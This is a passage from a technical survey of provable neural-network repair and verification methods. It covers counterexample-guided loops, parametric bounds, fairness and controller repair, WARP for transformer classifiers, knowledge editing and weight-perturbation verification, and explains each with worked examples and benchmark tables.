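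To extend the guarantee beyond the listed inputs, Majd and colleagues run NNRepLayer in a loop with a verifier. The verifier searches the repaired network for new violations, NNRepLayer repairs them, and the loop ends when the verifier proves that none remain. In a test with the ankle-angle limit, the condition held within a distance of 0.5 of every test sample after one round, and within a distance of 1 after three. If the loop ends and the verifier is sound, the condition holds on the whole input set. However, the loop is not guaranteed to end, since each repair may introduce new violations.

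## Repairs that must hold for every input in a region

Majd and colleagues alternate between a repair tool and a verifier. Goldberger and colleagues had tried such a loop in 2020, on the ACAS Xu network that breaks the rule about large vertical separation after "weak left". Their loop starts with a list containing one known violating input. Whenever the verifier finds another, the loop adds it to the list, returns to the original network and finds the smallest weight change that corrects every input on the list.

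The experiment allowed changes only to the output layer and measured them in the L1 norm. The first two repairs each altered one weight and the third altered two, and no weight changed by more than about 0.003. The program was stopped after several days, while the verifier was still checking the third repaired network.

After the third change, Goldberger and colleagues had a network that gave a permitted advisory on all the listed inputs. The size of that change was also a lower bound for any output-layer repair of the whole region, since such a repair must correct those inputs too. But the loop had not established whether the third network satisfied the property in the rest of the region. The violating inputs lay far apart, which they take as a sign that the fault was not minor.

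If the loop had ended, its result would have been the smallest output-layer repair of the whole region. The last network makes the smallest change that corrects every counterexample on the list. Any repair of the whole region must also correct those counterexamples, so it can't be smaller. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) proves this for such loops in general and examines when they end.

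### When the loop is certain to end

They treat region repair as a *robust optimisation* problem, in which the constraints must hold for every value of an uncertain quantity:

minimise J(θ)
subject to s(N_θ(x)) ≥ 0 for every x in the region

Here θ stands for the weights and biases, J is the cost of a choice of θ, and s is negative exactly when an output violates the property. The region contains infinitely many inputs, so there are infinitely many constraints, and the loop replaces them with a growing finite list. Whether that list ever becomes long enough depends on the model and on which violation the verifier returns:

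| Model | Input region | Violation returned | Does the loop always end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Polytope | The worst one | Yes |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid neuron | Box | The worst one | Yes |
| Neural network | Bounded | The worst one | Open |
| Neural network | Unbounded | The worst one | No |
| Any of these | Any | Any violation | No |

For a linear model and a linear property, the worst violation is always at a corner of the region. The region has finitely many corners, so the verifier eventually returns one that is already on the list. The current model is correct at every listed input, including this worst one, so no violation remains in the region. A single ReLU neuron is nonlinear, but its output only rises or only falls along each coordinate, so a corner is again among the worst points. In a deeper network, the worst input can lie anywhere inside the region and can move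 whenever the weights change, so neither argument applies.

The failure on unbounded regions already appears in a problem with one unknown:

minimise ReLU(−θ)
subject to ReLU(θ − x) + ReLU(−θ) ≥ 1 for every real number x

The solution is θ = −1, because the second term is then 1 for every x. Suppose the loop starts at θ = 0, where the objective is 0. The verifier returns x = 0, and raising θ to 1 corrects this input and keeps the objective at 0. The verifier then returns x = 1, the next repair raises θ to 2, and so on, with every repair moving θ further from the solution. This example needs an unbounded region. Those in ACAS Xu rules and robustness properties are bounded, so it doesn't settle whether the loop can run forever on them.

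The last row of the table matters more in practice, because most verifiers stop at the first violation they find. Suppose that θ − x must not be negative for any x between 0 and 1, and that |θ| should be as small as possible. The answer is θ = 1. A verifier that searches for the worst violation returns x = 1, so one repair is enough. A verifier that returns any violation might return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on, approaching 1/2. Each repair would raise θ only to the latest value, so θ would never pass 1/2.

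Boetius and colleagues tested whether this happens with real networks. They modified the verifier ERAN to either stop at the first violation or continue to the worst one. They ran both versions on 34 ACAS Xu networks that violate the "never the worst advisory" rule and on 50 repairs of a small MNIST classifier, each required to make it robust around 25 images. Using the worst violations tended to reduce the number of repair steps, but finding them took so long that stopping early was usually faster overall.

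A fast attack can save even more time. A *falsifier* searches for violations but cannot prove that none exist. On the MNIST classifier, Boetius and colleagues first ran an attack based on projected gradient descent, and called the verifier only when the attack found nothing more. The attack was about ten times faster than the verifier and sometimes found worse violations, and using it made the repairs considerably faster. (In these experiments, the repair step was further training with a penalty for violations, so the results are not minimal changes.)

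For linear models, the theory leads to a better method than the loop. If only corners matter, one can write a constraint for every corner and solve the whole problem at once. Boetius and colleagues did this for linear models that predict where a database stores a given key and must be off by no more than 100 positions. Their quadratic program produced a model within this limit in 72% of cases, compared with 58% and 30% for two tools that use the loop. The method is exact, so in the other 28% of cases no linear model meets the specification, apart from a small numerical margin.

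### Bounds that depend on the unknown weights

Listing a ReLU network's linear regions, as PRDNN does, or the corners of a box, as APRNN does, becomes impractical when there are many inputs. In *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, Tao and Thakur (2024) instead compute bounds on the output as functions of the unknown weights, then use a linear program to choose weights for which the bounds satisfy the property.

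The obstacle is the product of an unknown weight w and an input x that can take any value from l to u. For any given w, the largest value of w·x is the larger of l·w and u·w. An LP variable v is therefore an upper bound if

v ≥ l·w
v ≥ u·w.

Both constraints are linear in w and no longer involve the input. A lower bound works the same way with the signs reversed. This step is exact because the bound can equal the true maximum for every w.

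Take the small two-input network, and require that label 1 at least ties with label 2 for every input within 0.5 of (3, 4). Then x1 lies between 2.5 and 3.5, and x2 between 3.5 and 4.5. Only the hidden-layer weights may change. The sum entering the second hidden neuron is at most a + b, where

a ≥ 2.5·(2 + w2)
a ≥ 3.5·(2 + w2)
b ≥ 3.5·(−1 + w4)
b ≥ 4.5·(−1 + w4).

An upper bound H on that neuron's output must satisfy H ≥ 0 and H ≥ a + b. The first hidden neuron is never negative and counts in favour of label 1, so adding the constraint H ≤ 0 guarantees the tie. The smallest solution in the L∞ norm has w2 = w4 = −0.5, which gives a = 5.25 and b = −5.25. A change of 2/7 was enough for the single input (3, 4). Here 0.5 is also the true minimum for the whole box, because any smaller change leaves label 2 ahead at the corner (3.5, 3.5).

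In a deeper network, the bounds on the edited layer are unknowns, so Tao and Thakur fix the weights of later layers and let only their biases change, as APRNN does. They can also leave earlier layers unchanged and use ordinary bound propagation to get constant bounds on the edited layer's inputs. The resulting problem is an LP of size polynomial in the network's size, and it needs no case splits.

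However, the lower bounds on ReLUs are not exact. Tao and Thakur use c times the lower bound of the neuron's input, where c is a constant between 0 and 1 that they choose before solving the LP. If c is 0 for the first hidden neuron of the small network, the lower bound on its output is zero whatever the weights are. The LP then can't find a change to the hidden-layer weights that puts label 1 strictly ahead, although a large enough change would do so. Any solution of the LP is a proven repair, but if the LP has no solution, a repair may still exist.

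### What parametric bounds achieved

Tao and Thakur tested their tool, PREPARED, on 423 cases from the 2022 verification competition in which a network violates a property. It repaired every one in at most 45 seconds. They also built two loops that alternate between a verifier and an existing repair method. With ten minutes per case, the loop using gradient-based training repaired 185 and the one using APRNN repaired 117. In a harder test, each of 66 networks had to satisfy all its properties at once. PREPARED succeeded on 62, and the loops on 45 and 48.

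The competition's benchmarks don't include a measure of accuracy, so these figures don't show how much else the repairs changed. Further experiments show this for repairs that each had to make a classifier correct and locally robust on a list of images or sentences. The sentence classifier is a 12-layer version of BERT, a transformer for text.

| Network | Parameters | Listed inputs | Maximum change to an input | Proved robust, before and after | Accuracy, before and after | Time |
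|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 17.2 million | 50 | 0.5/255 | 0, 50 | 79.2%, 75.3% | 88 s |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 51.9 million | 50 | 1/255 | 0, 50 | 28.9%, 28.2% | 663 s |
| BERT classifier | – | 66 | 0.0001 | 60, 66 | 84.1%, 83.5% | 981 s |
| BERT classifier | – | 26 | 0.0005 | 24, 26 | 84.1%, 82.4% | 326 s |

On CIFAR-10, a loop based on certified training finished in 38 seconds but reduced accuracy to 57%. The loop with ordinary gradient-based training kept accuracy at 73.6% but took 80 minutes. PREPARED has the best balance of the three, but it weakened the networks elsewhere. On TinyImageNet, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with proven robustness fell from 20.5% to 16.8%. The verifier certified all 66 BERT sentences after the repair, but it had already certified 60 of them before.

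The method can also enforce physical laws. Tao and Thakur trained a network to simulate the slow flow of rock in the Earth's mantle, then edited it so that mass is conserved for every input in the convex hull of the training data (the training points and all weighted averages of them). The error in mass conservation on test data fell from about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹², the same level as in the reference simulation, while the average prediction error rose from 0.26% to 0.50%. In *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*, Tao and Thakur (2025) extended the approach to constraints on a network's gradients and tested it on language models including Llama 3 and Qwen 3.

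### How loose bounds rule out a good repair

Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, use the same kind of bound to remove discrimination. They require *individual fairness*, which means that a yes-or-no decision about a person must not change when only protected attributes such as gender, race or age change. The region around each listed person contains every version of that person with different protected attributes.

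Their example is a network with a protected attribute x1 between 0 and 8 and another attribute x2, which may vary between −1 and 1:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + 6·x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − 6·x2)
y = 1 − 0.1·h1 − 0.1·h2

The decision is "yes" if y is at least zero. A person at (4, 0) has y = 0.2, but changing only the protected attribute to 8 gives y = −0.6, so the network is unfair to this person.

A simple version of the repair edits only the output layer and uses fixed bounds on the hidden values. Both h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 14. Write u1 and u2 for the new output weights. With the bias left at 1, the constraints are

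p1 ≤ 0·u1 and p1 ≤ 14·u1
p2 ≤ 0·u2 and p2 ≤ 14·u2
1 + p1 + p2 ≥ 0.

With the old weights of −0.1, p1 and p2 are at most −1.4 and the last line gives −1.8. Raising both weights by 9/140 (about 0.064) brings them to −1/28, so p1 and p2 can both be −0.5 and the constraint holds.

This repair is much larger than necessary. h1 and h2 cannot both be 14, because x2 would have to be both 1 and −1. Their largest possible sum is 16, not 28, so the true minimum of y is −0.6 and raising each weight by 0.0375 is enough. If a user worried about side effects allows no parameter to change by more than 0.05, the simple version reports that no repair exists, because even when both weights and the bias rise by 0.05, its lower bound on y is 1.05 − 28·0.05 = −0.35.

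Ma and colleagues tighten the bounds by keeping track of how the hidden values depend on the inputs. The upper side of the triangle relaxation gives

h1 ≤ 0.7·(x1 + 6·x2) + 4.2
h2 ≤ 0.7·(x1 − 6·x2) + 4.2.

Adding the two lines cancels x2, so h1 + h2 is at most 1.4·8 + 8.4 = 19.6. A change of 0.049 per weight is now enough, which is just within the user's limit.

| Description of the hidden values | Largest h1 + h2 | Change needed per weight | Possible with a limit of 0.05? |
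|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds | 28 | 0.064 | No |
| Bounds that depend on the inputs | 19.6 | 0.049 | Yes |
| Exact set | 16 | 0.0375 | Yes |

The right combination of the two lines depends on the unknown weights, so a solver can't choose it in advance. Ma and colleagues therefore make the multipliers unknowns as well. If both output weights equal −t, for instance, multiplying each of the two lines by t and the limit x1 ≤ 8 by 1.4·t proves that y ≥ 1 − 19.6·t. The multipliers and the bound are linear in t. The method uses LP duality, the principle behind the multipliers in Marabou's proofs, to remove the products of weights and hidden values.

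Fairness requires the decision to be the same throughout the region, but either decision is acceptable. The program therefore has one binary variable per listed person to select "always yes" or "always no", which makes it a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). The number of binary variables doesn't depend on the size of the network.

A network that outputs "yes" for everyone is perfectly fair by this definition. A fairness repair therefore always exists unless something limits the changes, and loose bounds normally lead to larger changes rather than a failed search. Ma and colleagues found that the simple version did consistently make larger changes, and that it left the networks less accurate. But in robustness repair, where each input has a required label, loose bounds can rule out every repair. If the boxes around two sets of hidden values overlap and the two sets need different labels,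 no output layer can satisfy both.

### Fairness repair in practice

The full tool, PROF, first runs 200 steps of gradient descent on the layers before the output layer. These steps narrow the bounds on the hidden values, while a small set of training data helps preserve accuracy. The MILP then edits the output layer and provides the guarantee, and only this last edit is minimal.

Ma and colleagues tested PROF on classifiers for four sets of personal data, on income, credit risk, bank marketing and the risk of reoffending. The networks came from earlier work on fairness verification. Each repair covered 100 people and one protected attribute, and the tests used nine combinations of data set and attribute. The table gives averages. "Flipping" means fine-tuning on copies of the data with changed protected attributes. CARE and GRFT are earlier repair tools without guarantees.

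| Method | Listed people treated unfairly | People in the full data set treated unfairly | Accuracy lost, points | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 9.2% | 10.6% | – | – |
| Flipping | 3.6% | 4.1% | 1.8 | about 1 s |
| CARE | 3.3% | 4.5% | 2.4 | 244 s |
| GRFT | 2.8% | 3.0% | 3.3 | about 1 s |
| PROF | 0% | 0.4% | 2.3 | 18 s |

The zero is proven for the 100 listed people and all their variants, while the 0.4% is measured. GRFT also reached zero on the listed people in five of the nine combinations, so the guarantee made the most difference in the hardest cases. For age in the reoffending data, the original network treated 42 of the 100 people unfairly. GRFT reduced that to 16 and PROF to zero, though PROF lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. PROF also reached zero when two protected attributes could change together, and when people counted as similar despite a small difference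 in another attribute, such as one working hour per week.

The two repaired credit-risk networks may have become fair by giving almost everyone the same answer, and the reported figures don't rule this out. Both have an accuracy of 69.67% and show no unfairness, even on randomly generated applicants. About 70% of the applicants in the data set are good risks, so a network that approved everyone would have about the same accuracy.

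### Controllers, where the mistake comes before the violation

All the properties so far concern one output at a time, but a controller's harmful action often comes several steps before the accident. A car that approaches an obstacle too fast may already be unable to avoid it, even if it has not yet violated any property. Correcting the output in the last state before the collision would then not prevent it.

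Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, repair such controllers with a tool called ReachECO. It works on controllers that divide the possible states into a finite number of cells and take a single action in each. Their controllers learn by gradient descent but run as Boolean circuits, and a repair adds a small circuit that corrects the action in selected cells. The original weights stay as they are. The procedure has four steps:

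1. Starting from all allowed initial states, compute boxes that contain every state the system can reach after one step, two steps and so on.
2. If a box leads to an unsafe state, look for other actions from that box that avoid it.
3. If there are none, go back one step and look for a safe sequence of actions that is one step longer.
4. Once every failing box has a safe sequence, choose one action per cell that fits all the sequences and stays close to the original controller. Then resume step 1 from the earliest step that the change affects.

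Unlike the loop of Goldberger and colleagues, this procedure always ends, because there are finitely many cells, actions and time steps. It returns either a controller with a safety proof or "unknown". If it tries every action, it finds a repair whenever its approximation of the dynamics is precise enough to prove one safe. In practice, Kresse and colleagues restrict the actions to save time.

In the first task, a car follows another car that drives at constant speed. ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers and proved that the cars will not collide at any future time from about 96% of the safe starting states in which they are approaching each other. When given only the condition that a collision is unsafe, it took 19 seconds on average and changed the action in 12.6% of the cells. When also given the states from which a collision is unavoidable, it took 2 seconds and changed 8.2%.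 The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861.

Kresse and colleagues also built two loops that fine-tune a controller on the violations a verifier finds. When given information about the unavoidable collisions, these loops also produced certified controllers, but they changed far more behaviour. One took 25 seconds and altered about 97% of the actions. The other, on ordinary ReLU networks, took 29 minutes and altered 48%. A fine-tuning method given only the unsafe states produced no controller that avoided every collision in tests.

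The other two tasks needed very few changes. ReachECO certified three controllers for a docking manoeuvre. For the one that had most often behaved unsafely, it changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. For a car that has to reach a goal, it changed 39 cells in 42 seconds. The car's original controller had made no mistake in 1,000 simulated runs, but those runs almost never visited several of the repaired regions. Either the simulations had missed a rare danger, or the boxes were so loose that the tool repaired behaviour that was already safe. All three systems have only a few state variables, and Kresse and colleagues consider scaling to more variables the most important remaining problem.

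## WARP: repairing transformer text classifiers

PRDNN and APRNN can repair inner layers because the rest of the network acts as a linear function once the pattern of active neurons is fixed. In a transformer, an edit to an inner layer may pass through attention, layer normalisation and curved activation functions before it reaches the output. PRoViT, Nawas and colleagues' repair tool for vision transformers, avoids all of these by editing only the last layer.

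### Why earlier repairs stopped at the last layer

Repairing only the last layer is an LP, as in the watermark experiment. The layer has one row of weights per label, with one weight for each entry of the vector that the earlier layers produce. In ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer with 1,000 labels, that vector has 768 entries, so the LP has 769,000 unknowns, including the biases.

PRoViT shrinks this LP by changing only the rows of labels that occur in the repair set. The right label's new score must exceed the new scores of the other labels in the set and the original network's highest score for any label. Labels outside the set keep their old scores, so their scores also stay below the right label's. For 700 photographs altered by fog or brightness, with 14 labels, the LP had about 10,800 unknowns and took 261 seconds. The full LP took 28,115 seconds and ran out of memory on larger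 sets.

PRoViT repaired a larger vision transformer on 10,000 images with 20 labels in 52 minutes. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.02 percentage points, and accuracy on similar corrupted images rose by 31.7 points. Repairing ResNet152, a convolutional network, in the same way on 2,000 images lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 11.3 points. Nawas and colleagues do not explain why repairing the last layer works so much better in vision transformers.

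Text classifiers often have only two to five labels. With two labels and a 768-entry vector, the last layer has 1,536 weights, but the prediction depends only on the difference between the two rows, so a repair can adjust only 768 numbers and a bias. Each listed sentence adds a condition on these values. No last layer can meet all the conditions if the vector of a misclassified sentence is a weighted average of vectors from listed sentences with the other label.

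### The quadratic program

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, move the repair one layer inwards, to the dense layer just before the classifier. For a sentence that reaches this layer as the vector v, the rest of the computation is

z = W·v + b
h = σ(z)
s = Wc·h + bc

The activation function σ is ReLU in one model and tanh in the other. The vector s contains the label scores. The repair changes only W, which has 768 × 768 weights. The *gap* is the score of the required label minus the highest score among the other labels, so it is positive when the network gives the required label.

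The gap is not linear in W because of σ. WARP replaces the gap with its tangent at the current weights, solves for a weight change, computes a new tangent at the new weights, and repeats. Suppose a single weight w determines the gap as 2·tanh(w) − 1, and the gap must reach 0.5. At w = 0 the gap is −1 and the slope is 2, so the tangent reaches 0.5 at w = 0.75. The true gap there is 0.27. The next two rounds bring it to 0.473 and 0.499.

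Each round solves this program:

minimise (ρ/2)·‖β‖² + λ·(ξ1 + … + ξn)
subject to
a_i·β + ξ_i ≥ γs − gap_i, for each input i to repair
p_j·β ≥ γh − gap_j, for each input j to preserve
ξ_i ≥ 0, for each input i to repair

- β lists the unknowns that determine the weight change.
- gap_i and gap_j are the gaps at the current weights.
- a_i and p_j contain the slopes of these gaps with respect to β.
- γs and γh are the required margins, 1.0 for repaired inputs and 0.3 for preserved ones.
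- ξ_i is the amount by which a repair may fall short in this round.
- ρ = 2 and λ = 50 set the cost of a large change and of a shortfall.

The objective is convex and the constraints are linear, so a solver can find the optimum in polynomial time. Preserved inputs have no shortfall variables, so the program has no solution if their constraints conflict.

WARP also restricts the weight change to the form U·B. The columns of U are the r directions in which W has the strongest effect (its top left singular vectors), and β lists the entries of B. The default is r = 2, which gives 2 × 768 = 1,536 unknowns. Hsu and colleagues count 3,072 unknowns, the size of the fine-tuning adapter they compare against, but B has only half that many entries.

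This is no more than the number of weights in a two-label last layer, even though WARP edits an inner layer to have more room for changes. WARP recomputes U in every round, so successive changes can go in different directions. But the experiments compare it only with fine-tuning, not with a guaranteed repair of the last layer or with Tao and Thakur's PREPARED, which can edit the last several layers. They therefore don't test whether editing an inner layer was necessary.

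### Fine-tuning before the repair

Tangents are useless where the gap barely responds to the weights. In the small two-input network, suppose that label 1 must lead by 0.1 on the input (3, 4) and only the hidden layer may change. The first neuron is inactive, so the tangent is

gap ≈ −4 − 6·w2 − 8·w4.

The smallest change that brings this to 0.1, measured by the sum of squares, is w2 = −0.246 and w4 = −0.328. But the second neuron's sum is then −0.05, so both neurons are off and the true gap is 0. The new tangent is flat in every direction, so the next round can't make progress, even though changing each weight by 0.721 would be enough for a repair.

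Hsu and colleagues measure how strongly the gap responds to changes along the directions in U and call this the Gap Sensitivity Norm. Before the repair, they fine-tune the edited layer and the classifier for up to 30 steps on eight extra examples and keep the weights from the step with the highest norm. For BERT, the norm rose from 0.58 to 1.31 on one task and from 0.52 to 1.60 on the other. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, started at about 5 on both tasks and rose to 7.43 and 8.48.

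### Results on unseen attacks

They tested both models on two tasks with two labels each. In SST-2, the model classifies a sentence from a film review as positive or negative, and in RTE it decides whether one text implies another. The inputs to repair came from AdvGLUE, a collection of texts altered to fool language models, for instance with misspellings or synonyms. Each SST-2 repair covered 105 or 108 of these texts and had to preserve the model's classifications of 800 Yelp customer reviews. Each RTE repair covered 47 or 50 texts and had to preserve the model's classifications of 200 unaltered ones.

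In all four cases, WARP corrected every input listed for repair and preserved every input listed for preservation. Fine-tuning the whole network also corrected every input listed for repair, and it preserved at least 98% of those listed for preservation. LoRA, used here to train a rank-2 change to the same layer that WARP edits, corrected between 45.5% and 91.9% of the inputs listed for repair. The table shows percentage accuracy on unseen attacks of the same six types and on other unaltered ("clean") texts.

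| Model and task | Attacks, original | Attacks, LoRA | Attacks, full fine-tuning | Attacks, WARP | Clean, LoRA | Clean, full fine-tuning | Clean, WARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 22.3 | 56.7 | 50.2 | 69.0 | 97.5 | 93.6 | 91.4 |
| BERT, SST-2 | 23.2 | 60.0 | 56.7 | 64.7 | 98.0 | 93.8 | 92.7 |
| DistilBERT, RTE | 37.4 | 32.3 | 36.3 | 44.1 | 97.0 | 80.8 | 83.8 |
| BERT, RTE | 39.3 | 40.6 | 40.1 | 47.9 | 99.0 | 87.4 | 86.2 |

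WARP's largest lead is 18.8 percentage points, over full fine-tuning in the first row. It leads the better of the two baselines by 4.7 to 12.3 points. On RTE, all the repaired models are still less accurate on attacks than random guessing.

Accuracy on attacks can also be misleading, because these texts were chosen to fool models. A two-label classifier that gets 21% of them right could reach 79% by reversing every answer. WARP nearly did this to DistilBERT when it had no inputs to preserve. The repaired model classified 79.5% of the SST-2 attacks correctly, but only 0.8% of the clean texts.

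Preserving more inputs shifts the balance towards clean accuracy. With 2,400 preserved reviews instead of 800, DistilBERT scored 64.3% on attacks and 95.8% on clean texts, still 7.6 points ahead of LoRA on attacks. BERT scored 60.8% and 95.5%, so its lead over LoRA on attacks nearly vanished, and its clean accuracy was lower. (LoRA had only the 800 reviews to train on.)

The repairs took four to six rounds and between 9 and 77 seconds. Raising r to 32 increased the time to as much as 16 minutes without consistently improving the results. With r = 1, the program for BERT on RTE had no solution, and the model ended the run with 1.2% accuracy on clean texts.

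### Testing each guarantee

If the loop stops before its limit of 300 rounds, every repaired input is guaranteed to have a gap of at least 1.0, because the loop stops only after checking the gaps on the real network, not on the tangents. Running a fine-tuned network on the list gives the same assurance, and Nawas and colleagues accordingly count fine-tuning until every listed image is correct as a form of provable repair. WARP's theorem doesn't show that the loop will stop. If a program has no solution, a repair may still exist, since the program's constraints are only tangents.

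The program enforces the margin for preserved inputs only on the tangent, and the stopping test doesn't include these inputs. After the SST-2 repairs, 2 of DistilBERT's 800 preserved inputs and 14 of BERT's had gaps slightly below 0.3. All kept their labels, but Hsu and colleagues could establish this only by running the repaired network on them.

WARP preserves the labels that the model assigns after the preliminary fine-tuning. If fine-tuning breaks a correct answer, the quadratic program restores it only if the input is in the repair set. The original model had correctly classified six of the 108 texts that WARP repaired in DistilBERT on SST-2. Accuracy on the clean test texts doesn't measure this damage, because Hsu and colleagues included only texts that the fine-tuned model classified correctly. The 91.4% in the table therefore means that the quadratic program broke 8.6% of those correct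 answers.

The third guarantee is a radius around each repaired input:

radius = gap/(2·L), where L = ‖W‖·‖Wc‖

Here ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. If v moves by no more than the radius, the label stays the same. (L is meant to limit how fast the gap can change, but it can be too small by a factor of √2, because the gap is a difference between two scores. The 2 in the formula leaves enough room for this.)

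This protects only the vector v entering the edited layer. Replacing a word changes v by an amount that depends on all the earlier transformer layers, and WARP doesn't bound that amount, so the protection doesn't extend to word changes. The attacks were far outside the protected regions. For DistilBERT on SST-2, only 5 of 1,207 unseen attacks came within 20 protected radii of a repaired input, and the median distance was 37 radii.

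Hsu and colleagues also tried 1,000 random changes to v at growing distances. The label typically first flipped at 25 times the guaranteed radius for DistilBERT and at 250 to 400 times for BERT. They conclude that the true robustness is much greater than guaranteed. But random changes are a weak test, because in 768 dimensions even the best of 1,000 random directions has only about 12% of its length pointing towards the nearest boundary between labels. If that boundary is roughly flat, DistilBERT's factor of 25 shrinks to about 3.

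### Editing facts without guarantees

Model editors such as ROME and MEMIT work on much larger generative models, but they don't prove anything about the result. ROME changes one fact at a time, such as a country's continent. It locates a layer that influences the answer and adds a rank-one change to its weights so that the subject leads to the new answer. MEMIT spreads changes over several layers and can insert thousands of facts. Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) point out in *RepTran* that a repair request instead consists of a set of misclassified inputs, and that the correction should carry over to other inputs with the same fault.

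A successful edit can ruin the rest of the model. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes a single ROME edit that placed China in Antarctica and increased the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) 50-fold. In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-2-XL had lost all its earlier ROME edits after 25 in a row, whereas the six-billion-parameter GPT-J kept its MEMIT edits. MEMIT isn't reliably safe either. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026), 1,000 edits reduced a Mistral model's score on a general-knowledge test to 24%, where guessing gives 25%, although every edit still counted as successful.

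### What a guarantee for generated text has to specify

Guaranteed edits are possible in language models with more than a billion parameters. Tao and Thakur edited versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3 of this size in 9 to 32 minutes. Their constraints apply to how much each token contributes to a sentiment judgement on up to 200 listed sentences, not to the text the model writes. To constrain generated text, someone first has to define what counts as correct, which can be hard. Tao and Thakur give safety properties for chatbots as an example.

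Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, propose a definition for toxic text. Their method works as follows:

1. The model continues a prompt, always choosing the token with the highest score. A separate classifier rates the toxicity of the growing text, and the method looks for the token most responsible when the rating first exceeds 0.1.
2. It tries the 30 highest-scoring tokens at that position and sorts them into toxic and acceptable ones.
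3. A quadratic program changes the output layer so that the best acceptable token outscores the leading toxic ones by 0.1.
4. The model writes the continuation again. The method keeps the change only if the toxicity rating rises by no more than 0.02.

The repair changes only the output layer, so the program needs no tangents as long as the vector entering that layer stays fixed. In GPT-2, for example, the output layer normally shares its weights with the layer that encodes the input tokens, so a repair has to separate the two first to keep that vector fixed.

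The guarantee depends on all of these choices. It assumes that the model always picks the highest-scoring token. If the model instead samples tokens according to their probabilities, as chatbots usually do, a lead of 0.1 makes the acceptable token only about 10% more likely than the toxic one. The margin also covers only the listed toxic tokens, so an unlisted token could still score highest. The final check covers the whole continuation, but it relies on the toxicity classifier. It also limits only how much the toxicity rating can rise, and doesn't require the rating to fall below 0.1.

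The guarantee also covers only the prompts used in the repair. For GPT-2, nine of 42 training prompts needed repair. Average toxicity fell by 71% on 1,886 other prompts, while perplexity on ordinary text rose by 7%. These are measurements. A guarantee for unseen prompts would require defining the set of prompts and bounding the vectors that all of them produce at every step of the continuation.

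## ModelStar and BFAVerifier: proving that no small weight change breaks a network

All the guarantees so far assume the network runs with exactly the weights the tool checked, but in practice the weights often change. Engineers *quantise* networks for small devices, which means rounding each weight to one of a limited number of levels, such as 256. Analog chips store weights as physical quantities that vary slightly from one chip to the next. Bits in memory can also flip, by accident or because of an attack. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses certain rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip.

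Weight-perturbation verification checks whether a property holds for every weight setting in a given set. ModelStar, an extension of the verifier NNV, handles sets in which many weights each change slightly, while BFAVerifier covers flips of a few bits in one stored weight or bias.

### The smallest breaking change

Goldberger and colleagues searched for the smallest change that alters a label. A verifier can certify only changes smaller than that, all of which leave the label the same. For the hidden layer of the small two-input network at (3, 4), the limit is 2/7 per weight if a tie counts as a failure.

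In large networks, the exact number is usually impractical to compute, but it can be bounded from both sides. A sound verifier that uses relaxations gives only a lower bound, since it may fail to certify a safe range. Any breaking change, however it is found, gives an upper bound.

*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks and its Applications* (2026) relates the size of a breaking change to a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the outputs can change as the weights change. In the small network, label 2 leads by 2·(h2 − h1) = 4. A change of δ per weight moves each hidden value by at most 7δ, so the lead shrinks by at most 28δ and stays positive as long as δ is below 1/7. The true limit is twice as high, because h1 stays at zero for changes this small and only h2 moves. The calculation is quick and sound, but it underestimates the limit here because it ignores which neurons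 are active.

Attacks give upper bounds on the radius that a verifier can certify. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, used projected gradient descent to attack the weights of a CIFAR-10 classifier. At a perturbation radius of 0.001, accuracy fell from 58.73% to 13.08%, close to random guessing. For at least 78% of the images that the network had classified correctly, a weight change of this size therefore causes a misclassification, so no sound verifier can certify those images at this radius. A network trained with a penalty for sensitivity to weight changes started at 47.28% accuracy and still reached 36.82% under the same attack.

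The two bounds can be compared only if they apply to the same weights, norm and inputs. In the small network, for example, the limit is 1 for the output layer but 2/7 for the hidden layer.

### Uncertain weights as a star set

In ordinary verification, the unknown numbers that multiply a star set's generators describe the uncertain input. Zubair, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ModelStar*, use the weight changes as the unknown numbers. For the hidden layer of the small network and the input (3, 4), the star set is

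(z1, z2) = (−5, 2) + w1·(3, 0) + w2·(0, 3) + w3·(4, 0) + w4·(0, 4),
where each of w1 to w4 lies between −δ and δ.

This description contains exactly the pairs of sums that the layer can produce. Each weight can have its own range, and one unknown can also shift several weights together.

The drawback is that every weight adds a generator, and one layer can have hundreds of thousands of weights. ModelStar can merge them so that only one generator per neuron remains:

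(z1, z2) = (−5, 2) + a·(1, 0) + b·(0, 1)
with a and b between −7δ and 7δ.

In a fully connected layer, merging loses no precision because each weight affects only one neuron. A convolutional layer uses the same weight at many positions, so merging can lose precision. Suppose one uncertain weight shifts two neurons by the same amount, up to δ in either direction. The difference between the neurons stays the same, but merging treats their shifts as independent, which allows the difference to change by up to 2δ.

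The set then passes through the rest of the network. At a ReLU, NNV can either split the set into an active and an inactive part, which keeps it exact, or approximate it with the triangle relaxation. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared the two methods on the ACAS Xu rule about an intruder straight ahead and approaching, with fixed weights. The exact method proved the rule for 42 networks in 1,371 seconds, and the approximate method proved it for 29 in 52 seconds. The weight experiments use the approximate method, so some of their results are "unknown".

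### Why earlier methods certify less

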